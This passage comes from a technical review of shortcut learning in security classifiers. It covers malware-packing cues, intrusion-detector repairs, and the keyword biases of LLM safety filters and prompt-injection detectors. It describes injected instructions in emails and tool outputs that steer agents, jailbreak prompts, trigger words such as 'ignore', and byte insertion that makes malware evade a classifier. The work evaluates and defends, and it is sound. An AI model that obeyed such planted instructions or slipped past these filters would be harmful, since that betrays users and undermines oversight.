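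None of the study's mixes contains unpacked malware, so the study cannot measure how often these classifiers would miss such files. Aghakhani and colleagues had removed 5,752 malicious files that seemed unpacked, after manually checking 20 and finding unpacking code in 18. Mohammed and Zhang report that XGBoost, a gradient boosting method, used the same cues as TabNet, but their importance scores for the two models on the first mix are identical in all five runs, which looks like a copying error. The other mixes are therefore better evidence that the two models used the same cues.

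### What survives packing in malware images

Two Delft theses from June 2026 studied a different task, sorting synthetic malware into families using images of the files. Most families appeared with every packer, so packing alone could not identify the family. The experiments instead show which cues remain after packing.

Rietveldt trained a separate network for each of eleven packers. On files from their own packer, eight networks had F1 scores of at least 0.99, and the three for versions of UPX scored 0.80–0.95. A network trained on unpacked files scored about 0.7 on files whose packer encrypted or compressed only the code section, but 0.15 or less on files whose packer rearranged the whole file. It had evidently learned the layout of the files. *Packing induced bias in deep learning malware classifiers* (2026) similarly reports that its models' performance dropped sharply on packers absent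 from training.

Some networks extracted information from encrypted code. When all files used the same key, hiding the encrypted code lowered the F1 score from about 0.99 to 0.95 or 0.88, depending on the encryption method. With random keys, hiding it left the score at about 0.98. A fixed key turns the same code into the same encrypted bytes, which a network can memorise. This cue is predictive and has a clear cause, but it stops working when the key changes.

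*Malware Through the Lens of Computer Vision* (Cardeira, 2026) compared four ways of turning a file into an image, using unpacked files and files packed with six packers. The best method, in which each pixel represents the randomness of a short stretch of bytes, was at least 99.6% accurate in every condition. However, a random forest given only the file size was 94–100% accurate in every condition except MPRESS, where its accuracy was 52.5%. Every unpacked file also had a near-duplicate in another cross-validation fold.

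The files packed with MPRESS had no near-duplicates, yet the randomness images still gave 99.6%. Cardeira concludes that the networks use both shortcuts and real evidence of the family. The result rules out complete reliance on size or near-duplicates, but something else about how the synthetic files were generated may also identify each family.

### Four tests for a cue

An auditor can judge a cue by asking four questions. The table applies them to packing, build-tool traces and source addresses.

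| Question | Packing | Build-tool trace | Source address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link to the label have a cause that will persist? | Partly. Malware authors gain from hiding code, but honest developers also have lasting reasons to pack | Only while an author keeps the same tools | Only while the same party controls the address |
| Does the link hold across sources? | Weakly, and individual packers can change sides | Often not | Rarely, since another network has other machines |
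| Can an adversary change the cue cheaply? | Switching packers is easy, but giving up packing exposes the code | Usually | Usually |
| Does using the cue cause errors on an identifiable group? | Yes, developers who pack their software | Yes, developers who use the same tools as malware authors | Yes, honest users in the same address range |

Aghakhani and colleagues tested a build-tool cue across packers, using the Rich Header, a part of many Windows programs that records which tools built them. A classifier that used only this header had F1 scores of 0.86–0.95 on files from five packers that preserve it, but it flagged practically every harmless file from the four packers that usually remove it. Even the high scores may be inflated, because the packed files were copies of programs in the collection that supplied the training data. The .eh_frame section that seemed to reveal the compiler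 in de Jonge's images is a similar cue.

The answers can conflict. Suppose investigators have confirmed that an attacker controls a certain server. Its address is good evidence today, although it fails the test across networks and the attacker can move to another server. The address is better kept on a blocklist with an expiry date than in a neural network, which would keep the association until someone retrained it. If a detector has instead learned the address of the attacking machine in a test network, as several traffic classifiers probably did, that address is linked to attacks only in the recorded traffic.

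A company that monitors only its own network can also disregard a classifier's failure on data from other sources. For instance, the address of the company's backup server can help explain a large nightly transfer, even though that address means nothing on other networks.

A cue can be easy to manipulate and still be relevant. The wording of a ransom note bears directly on whether a program is ransomware, but the program's author can rewrite it in a minute. The third question mainly concerns how long a cue will remain useful once attackers know about it. Aghakhani and colleagues showed that an attack may need little effort. They took 2,494 malicious files that a classifier had detected and inserted byte sequences and strings common in harmless files, without changing what the programs did. After an average of 34 additions, the classifier labeled 2,483 of the files harmless.

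The main objection to using Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features in security is that, by definition, an adversary can remove or reverse their link to the label. The objection is much weaker when nobody is trying to mislead the classifier, such as when a company sorts its own archive by file type. The main question then is whether the pattern holds in new data.

Packing produces the hardest conflict, because its link to malware has a real cause but acting on it harms a known group. At the rates Aghakhani and colleagues found, blocking every packed program would block half of all harmless programs. Using packing to choose files for closer inspection does less harm but achieves little. Among 10,000 files of which 100 are malicious, an analyst would have to inspect 5,025 packed files to find 75 malicious ones. A random selection of the same size would contain about 50. A detector can reasonably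 give packing a small weight alongside other evidence. If it does, the developer should report false alarms separately for packed and unpacked harmless files, because an overall rate could hide the fact that the detector flags nearly every packed file.

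## Repairing a classifier that uses a shortcut

The best repair for a shortcut depends on how much the auditor knows about it. An auditor who knows the cue and how it got into the data can collect new data without it. One who knows only the cue can remove it from the input or train the model not to respond to it. One who knows only that the classifier does badly on certain groups can give those groups more weight in training.

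### Judging a repair

A held-out test can make a successful repair look like a failure. In the earlier example, where packing indicates the correct class 99% of the time, a classifier that switches from packing to behaviour drops from 99% to 90% accuracy on held-out files. But on the files where packing indicates the wrong class, its accuracy rises from zero to 90%.

Rare groups also have little effect on an average. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water together make up 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures. In a test set with the same mix, raising accuracy by 20 points on both groups adds one point to the average, while losing 5 points on the common combinations lowers it by almost five.

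The auditor therefore needs test data in which the cue is absent or reversed. Removing a cue doesn't always make it neutral. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe pictures in which a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half is the shortcut. If a tester blacks out that half, a network may still take it for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Reversing the cue avoids this problem, but a reversed test alone would give a high score to a classifier that had learned to predict the opposite of what the cue suggests. The safest report gives accuracy separately for examples where the cue is right, wrong and missing.

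### Collecting new data

The researchers behind *In Search of netUnicorn* built a platform for repeating network recordings with small changes. They used it to repair detectors of brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one common password after another on a web server. They trained four models on traffic from a campus network in Santa Barbara and tested them on traffic from machines in several commercial clouds. After each round they extracted decision trees with Trustee, looked for a shortcut, traced it to the way they had made the recordings, and recorded again. These are the F1 scores:

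| Model | Round 1: campus | Round 1: clouds | Round 2: campus | Round 2: clouds | Round 3: campus | Round 3: clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In the first round, all four models relied almost entirely on the time-to-live counter, which also revealed the attackers' machines in CIC-IDS-2017. Nearly all the machines producing harmless traffic were the same distance from the recording point, so their packets had the same value. In the clouds, harmless packets had other values, and the models mistook them for attacks.

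The team then used a more varied mix of machines for both kinds of traffic, but the trees relied on a second shortcut, the window size in the server's first reply. A server under attack may reduce its window because it is overloaded, so the field has some relevance to the task, but the team judged it too little to justify relying on the field so heavily. For the third round, the team changed the attack tool to open a new connection for every password, which also slowed the tool down, and recorded more harmless traffic of more kinds. The trees now started with packet sizes and how much they varied, which plausibly reflect a program repeating similar requests.

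Scores on the campus data fell as scores in the clouds rose. A developer who saw only the campus scores would have kept the first set of models. The third round changed several things at once, so removing the window shortcut may not account for the whole improvement. The team also used the cloud scores to decide whether to continue, so a third network not used for those decisions would have given a fairer final test.

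Deleting the suspect field from the existing data was less reliable. Without the window size, the simple neural network's score on the second round's data rose from 0.62 to 0.91 and TabNet's rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But the random forest's score fell from 0.69 to 0.63 and gradient boosting's fell from 0.61 to 0.58, possibly because these models then relied on other cues. Collecting more data in the original way after the first round lowered the average score in the clouds from 0.60 to 0.54.

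New recordings remove a shortcut only if someone thinks to vary the feature it relies on. The repaired models' average score was 0.84 when the team attacked with another password-guessing program, Hydra. Training on attacks from both programs raised the average to 0.93.

### Removing the cue from the input

Sometimes the auditor can't repeat the data collection, or an attacker could supply the cue at will. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) studies such a case. Some malware finds its operator's server by generating thousands of domain names and looking them up one by one. The operator needs to register only one, but a defender would have to block them all. Neural networks given only the domain name had reached 99.9% accuracy at distinguishing these names from the failed lookups in ordinary traffic.

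Drichel and Meyer computed attributions for every character, grouped similar explanations and inspected the groups. They found five biases:

- Length: no malicious name in the training data had more than 59 characters, but many harmless ones did.
- Dots: harmless names had 7.1 on average, and malicious ones had 1.1.
- The prefix "www.": it began only 0.3% of the training names, but nearly all of those were harmless.
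- The ending, such as ".com": the network tended to treat unfamiliar endings as harmless.
- Validity: 7.6% of the harmless names could not exist on the internet at all, whereas every malicious name was valid. Many harmless names also belonged to the university that supplied the data.

Drichel and Meyer then tested how easily an attacker could exploit these biases. When they added "www." to 585,907 malicious names that the networks had detected, the networks missed 74% of them. In another test, they left the malware Mirai out of the training data. The networks caught every Mirai name ending in ".online" or ".tech" and missed every one ending in ".support". No training name ended in ".support" or ".tech", but the networks responded to the "ch" in ".tech" because the Swiss ending ".ch" was common among the malicious training names.

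The operator can choose the ending and anything before the registered name freely, so Drichel and Meyer kept only the registered part, such as "example" in "www.example.com". They also removed invalid names and used each registered part only once. The table shows how performance changed as they removed more of the biased information, retraining the network each time:

| Input | Accuracy | Malicious names detected | False alarms |
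|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Valid, varied names | 96.9% | 98.1% | 4.2% |
| The same without endings | 95.4% | 97.9% | 7.1% |
| The same without prefixes | 93.1% | 93.7% | 7.6% |
| Registered part only | 89.1% | 88.8% | 10.5% |

Some of the 10.8-point drop comes from a harder test, because the second row also leaves out harmless names that were easy to recognise. The rest comes from giving the classifier less information. The final network missed two malware families completely.

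A repaired classifier did better in a more realistic test. Drichel and Meyer trained it on university traffic from 2017 and tested it on about 311 million harmless names, recorded on a company's network 17 months later, and on malicious names from the same month. It detected 85.7% of the malicious names, averaged over 46 families, and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is probably lower than in the laboratory because real traffic repeats many familiar names. Even so, 0.5% of 311 million is about 1.6 million alarms, and Drichel and Meyer advise against acting on a single name. The test shows that the repaired classifier works on another organization's traffic, but not how much the repair helped, because it includes no score for the original classifier on the company's data.

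One proposal is to run the original and repaired networks side by side, so that the repair doesn't leave whole malware families undetected. If only the repaired network raises an alarm, an attacker may be exploiting one of the biases. If only the original does, the input may come from a family that the repaired network cannot recognise. Running both keeps the useful part of the biased information without letting an attacker use it to evade both networks.

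Someone normally has to identify a shortcut before it can be removed. Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, tried to avoid this by training a second network to make small changes to each picture that worsen the classifier's predictions as much as possible. A small network can make only simple changes, so it tends to erase simple cues. When a coloured dot revealed the class in CIFAR-10 pictures, this method raised accuracy on clean pictures from 28.5% to 70.5%, while a classifier trained without dots reached 75.1%. It helped less with a watermark across the whole picture, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0%. The method relies on shortcuts being smaller than the real evidence. In vulnerable code the opposite is often true, since the flaw may be in one line while indentation runs through the entire function.

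### Penalising attribution

An auditor may know where the irrelevant information is but be unable to cut it out cleanly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave it in the input and penalise the model for responding to it. Someone first marks the irrelevant inputs in a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter for example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

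−Σ y_nk ln ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives class k for example n. The second adds up the squared gradients at the marked inputs, so it grows when a small change to an irrelevant input would change the prediction. The third keeps the weights θ small. Ross and colleagues chose λ₁ to make the first two terms similar in size, and in most of their experiments λ₁ was 1,000.

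Penalising a network for using chosen parts of the input can change which rule it learns. In one experiment on small artificial pictures, either the corners or the top row was enough to determine the class. The network always learned to use the corners without the penalty, but learned to use the top row when the corners were penalised. This required masks marking the corners in about 5% of the pictures, or in only 50 pictures if every training batch included some of them.

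If nobody knows which inputs to mark as irrelevant, the same penalty on input gradients can be used to train several models that rely on different inputs. Ross and colleagues train one model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, train another model that is penalized for using them, and repeat until accuracy falls. An expert then chooses among the models that are about equally accurate.

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, later tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch whose shade indicated the correct digit during training but was misleading in the test. The penalty raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, as high as training without patches. It did not improve accuracy on photographs of skin lesions, which was 88.4% before and 88.1% after.

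They also measured how much each explanation method highlighted the patch before and after the repair. The score fell from 23.1% to zero for gradients, which the penalty targets directly, from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. LIME probably overstates the remaining reliance, since the repaired network was as accurate as one that had never seen a patch. But an auditor should not accept a repair just because the explanation method used in training no longer highlights the cue. In the earlier example, the file's malware score is capped at 1, and the gradient for packing is zero. The penalty would therefore be zero too, even though packing alone is enough for the maximum score.

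### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group DRO, instead looks for the model θ that minimises

max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. A group is usually a combination of a cue and a label, but it can also be a customer, a packer or a network on which the classifier does badly. The developer needs to know the group of every training example, though not of new inputs.

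Here are made-up losses for two malware classifiers. Classifier A relies on packing and classifier B on behaviour:

| Group | Files | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed, malicious | 4,900 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Unpacked, harmless | 4,900 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Packed, harmless | 100 | 2.50 | 0.35 |
| Unpacked, malicious | 100 | 3.00 | 0.40 |
| Average over files | | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Worst group | | 3.00 | 0.40 |

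Ordinary training prefers A, because 0.08 is less than 0.23. Worst-group training prefers B, because 0.40 is less than 3.00.

In practice, the algorithm changes the group weights gradually. At each update, it multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If all four groups start at 25% and η is 1, one update with A's losses changes the weights to 3%, 3%, 35% and 59%, in the order of the table. The next adjustment to the model then depends mostly on the two groups that contradict the packing rule. Real training uses a much smaller η, so the weights change more slowly.

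This does little if the network can memorise its training data. Once it classifies every training example correctly with near-certainty, the loss is close to zero in every group, including the worst. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by penalising large weights much more than usual or by ending training early. They tested this on Waterbirds, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities (CelebA), where gender was the cue, and on sentence pairs (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" were the cue. The middle columns show accuracy on the worst group:

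| Dataset | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, usual settings | Worst-group training, stopped early | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% to 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% to 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% to 81.4% |

Early stopping alone, with ordinary training, lowered accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 6.7%, because the network had learned the common cases but not yet the exceptions.

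Models also generalise less well on small groups. In one Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to testing for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and the developer chooses C. If C is 1, this adds 0.10 for a group of 100 files and 0.014 for a group of 4,900.

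The objective protects against changes in how common each group is, but not against changes within a group. If all the packed harmless files in training came from one packer, low loss on that group is weak evidence of how well the classifier will handle harmless files from another packer.

### Retraining the last layer

Worst-group training usually requires retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this is often unnecessary, because a network that relies on a shortcut may have learned the relevant features as well. They trained networks on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they put the test birds on a plain grey background, it rose to 94%, almost as high as for a network trained on grey backgrounds.

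The last layer of such a network multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues keep everything before that layer, discard the layer itself, and fit a new one to a small set in which all groups are the same size. If z is the vector of internal features and y is +1 or −1, the new weights w minimise

Σ ln(1 + e^(−y w·z)) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The second term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The balanced set matters because the background no longer predicts the bird there, so a weight on the background doesn't reduce the loss. They fit the layer ten times to different balanced samples and average the weights. These are their results, with published figures for worst-group training for comparison:

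| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, worst-group training | Average, ordinary | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average fell on all four datasets while the worst group improved. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its cues include mentions of religion or gender. These mentions resemble the trigger words in prompt filters, which the next section covers.

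The method needs group labels only for the small balanced set, which should consist of examples that the network has not trained on. It also needs a network that has already learned the relevant features. The Waterbirds network was first trained on ImageNet, where it probably learned many of the features it used to recognize birds. A malware classifier trained from scratch lacks this pretraining. Networks trained from scratch on two-part pictures often learned the harder half. They did not do so reliably when one half showed an easy digit that always matched the label and the other showed a car or a truck. Shah and colleagues had used similar pictures to demonstrate extreme simplicity bias.

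### When exceptions are scarce

In those experiments, the smallest group in each dataset had at least dozens of examples, and often more than a thousand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tested repairs with far fewer. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the label for 98% of the images in one or both classes, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each rare group. One uncorrected network scored 99.0% on its validation images and 55.3% on a test set with groups of equal size.

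Besides last-layer retraining and worst-group training, they tested three methods that build on explanations. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction v in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC replaces the features a with

a − [v · (a − z)] v

where v has length 1 and z is the average for examples without the cue. This moves every example to the same position along v, so the later layers can no longer tell whether the cue was present. RR-ClArC instead penalises the network for responding to changes along v, much as Ross and colleagues penalise responses to marked inputs.

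The third method, CFKD, alters each image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the network must have reacted to something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with the original label.

Delzer and Bender measured accuracy separately in four groups and averaged the results. The last column here is the mean over their nine test cases:

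| Repair | What it needs | Test cases improved | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a balanced set | 8 of 9 | 68.8% |
| Worst-group training | Group labels for all training data | 9 of 9 | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Examples with and without the cue, labelled | 9 of 9 | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | The same | 8 of 9 | 78.9% |
| CFKD | A reliable teacher | 8 of 9 | 84.1% |

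CFKD had the best score in six of the nine cases, but it had an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data that the other methods never saw. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a test by an unconnected group would be more convincing. In one case, detecting breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD brought no improvement, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why. Last-layer retraining did best there, with 81.8% compared with 75.4% for the uncorrected network.

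Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage in most of the other cases. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender reused 32 training images for the balanced set instead of setting aside new ones. The networks had usually memorised those images already, so retraining had almost no loss left to reduce. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, with 93 images per group, the method raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD. Its low average is therefore evidence against using it with a few images the network has already been trained on, but not against the method in general.

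The need for labels was a bigger obstacle than the choice of method. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them by grouping heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done to find the aeroplane padding. This gave usable labels in only five of the nine cases, and they usually had to draw the groups by hand. In one attempt, the tissue images were grouped by whether they had a black bar across them instead of by hospital. With labels from heatmaps, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles was 68.8%, lower than with no repair.

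Choosing the final model was also unreliable. With two validation images in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image moves the average of the four groups by 12.5 points. Methods with many settings were affected most, because a developer who tries hundreds of combinations will find some that classify both images correctly by luck. Worst-group training has few settings, which may explain why its modest gains were consistent. All these results come from one neural network design and from images with two classes, so the ranking of methods may not hold for malware or network traffic.

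Most of these repairs are impossible if a rare group is empty. Mohammed and Zhang's most lopsided dataset, for instance, had no packed harmless files and no unpacked malware. Worst-group training cannot compute a loss for these two groups, last-layer retraining cannot build a balanced set, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that contains files both with and without the cue. CFKD can create the missing examples for images, but for malware it would have to unpack a program without breaking it. A developer can fill one of the empty groups by packing harmless programs, as Aghakhani and colleagues did, but someone has to find unpacked malware to fill the other.

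## Checking the filters that guard language models

Companies that run language models often use classifiers to check the models' inputs or outputs. A safety filter labels a user's prompt, or the model's answer, as harmful or harmless. A prompt-injection detector checks for hidden instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as a line in an email that tells the agent to forward the user's files. The agent may follow an instruction that the detector misses, or be unable to finish its task if the detector flags an ordinary email.

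Developers usually assemble the training data from separate harmful and harmless collections. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) describes a dataset with 445,752 jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14 sources. A prompt's source can then reveal its label.

The data used to train filters that judge answers has a similar problem. Developers often get harmless answers to harmful prompts from models that refuse such requests, and harmful answers from models without safety training. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, and found that all 10,651 of its refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". Filters trained on this and a similar dataset gave refusal wording too much weight when judging whether an answer was harmful.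 Filters trained on Aegis2, which has a wider variety of harmless answers, relied on refusal wording much less.

### Keywords in safety filters

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how strongly each word w in a filter's training data was associated with a label y. They used local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

The first factor gives common words higher scores. Suppose half of all words come from harmful prompts. A word that makes up 1% of the text and comes from a harmful prompt 90% of the time scores 0.009 × ln 1.8, or 0.0053. A word that makes up 0.01% of the text and occurs only in harmful prompts scores 0.0001 × ln 2, or 0.00007. In the data for the WildGuard filter, the top words for the safe label were mostly question words, because safe prompts tended to be questions and harmful ones tended to be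 commands.

To test whether filters relied on such words, Tasawong and colleagues took the 100 words most associated with harm and combined up to 100 of them into meaningless prompts. As the number of words grew, WildGuard and another filter, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of these prompts relative to prompts made of random words. The strangeness of a word list therefore cannot fully explain the rejections. But some of the 100 words, such as "controversial", do suggest a sensitive topic. Words associated with safe prompts caused the opposite error, and NemoGuard was much more prone to it than WildGuard.

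The team then tested six filters (ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard 3, two versions of Aegis, WildGuard and NemoGuard) on six benchmarks. The table shows WildGuard's results. The last two columns give the average share of words in each benchmark's safe prompts that WildGuard's training data linked to each label. In the safe training prompts, these shares were 33.0% and 16.5%.

| Benchmark | Recall | Precision | F1 | Safe-linked words | Harm-linked words |
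|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 91.5% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 85.1% | 92.6% | 88.7% | 17.5% | 27.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 99.0% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 3.7% | 31.2% |
| OpenAIMod | 95.8% | 58.2% | 72.4% | 7.3% | 26.3% |
| ToxicChat | 91.2% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% |
| ORBench | 99.2% | 39.9% | 56.9% | 14.6% | 29.8% |

WildGuard did best on XSTest, where the keywords were closest to those in its training data. On ORBench it caught nearly all 683 harmful prompts, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 1,020 harmless ones. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the fall in precision to the change in keywords.

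The benchmark scores are weak evidence that these filters respond to keywords, and the tests with word lists are better evidence. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains, and the safe prompts from ORBench came from its hard subset. All six filters had lower F1 scores on ORBench than on XSTest. NemoGuard's results are even evidence against this explanation. ORBench's safe prompts closely matched NemoGuard's training data in their keywords, yet the filter's precision on ORBench was 46.1%. XSTest's safe prompts had nearly the reverse mix of keywords, and the filter's precision there was 83.0%.

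Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the shortcut from WildGuard's output. Shuffling a prompt removes most of its meaning but keeps its keywords, so the output for the shuffled prompt estimates their effect:

f_new(X) = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and λ is a weight based on the share of keywords linked to one label. These are the averages over the six benchmarks:

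| Keywords corrected for, with α = 1 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harm-linked | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Safe-linked | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

The correction mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Many correct classifications had also relied on the keywords, and subtracting the keywords' effect did not enable WildGuard to detect intent. The highest F1 score at any correction strength was 80.8%. Tasawong and colleagues recommend more varied training data and training methods that make filters learn the meaning of a prompt.

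### Harmless prompts with trigger words

Prompt-injection detectors have a similar weakness for words such as "ignore", which is common in attacks but also occurs in questions like whether a programmer can ignore a warning. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set, NotInject, to measure this:

1. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and selected words that ranked much higher in the attacks.
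2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that were not typical of attacks.
3. A language model wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, with 113 sentences for each number. The researchers then checked all 339 by hand.

Since every sentence is harmless, every alarm is a false positive. The table compares these with false positives on ordinary harmless prompts and with the share of real attacks that each system caught:

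| System | False positives, NotInject | False positives, ordinary prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

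PromptGuard had the highest false-positive rate on NotInject, at 99.1%, but it also flagged most ordinary prompts. ProtectAI v2 is clearer evidence of keyword bias, because its false-positive rate tripled when trigger words were present. NotInject alone is not enough to choose a detector, since LlamaGuard 3 raised almost no false alarms but missed more than 70% of attacks.

To find words that their own detector, InjecGuard, was biased against, Li and Liu gave a first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any alarm revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. When they instead fine-tuned the existing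 detector on the new sentences, the false positive rate was still 31.9%. The same language model wrote both the new training sentences and the NotInject sentences, apparently from the same instructions, so the NotInject results probably overstate how well the method works on other text.

Some newer filters do much better on NotInject, although false positives can still rise with the number of trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that when sentences had three trigger words instead of one, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for Granite, from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard, and from zero to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives. Each group has 113 sentences, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5% is only four sentences.

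Detectors trained specifically on injections still wrongly flag harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), two such detectors flagged 38% and 47% of difficult harmless inputs. Two broader filters flagged 15% and 18%, but missed far more attacks. Raising the alarm threshold did not solve the problem, because about a third of the wrongly flagged inputs received attack probabilities above 0.9.

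### Detectors on an agent's own data

An agent's detector mostly reads records and confirmations from software tools, which look quite different from the sentences in NotInject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on such outputs. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without any attack, so that all the outputs were harmless. Liu then repeated the calls with attacks planted in the data and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. The third test, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code. The table shows five of the detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each threshold so that 1% of harmless inputs in that test raised an alarm:

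| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo, default threshold | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard, formerly called InjecGuard, classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence, and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. Across all 15 detectors, false-positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%.

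PIGuard's published training data explains its high BIPIA score. The data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, although none of the attacks in Liu's test. It also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data, and that training on the words of an attack does not help much when the surrounding text is new. Horizon-Labs supports this conclusion, because its training data included documents and tool responses but no attacks from either agent benchmark.

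### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin tested what happens when a detector has seen no examples from the test dataset's source. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin combined 18 datasets, merged two similar ones, and repeatedly trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. These are the AUCs for probes on four language models:

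| Language model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. When InjecAgent was held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

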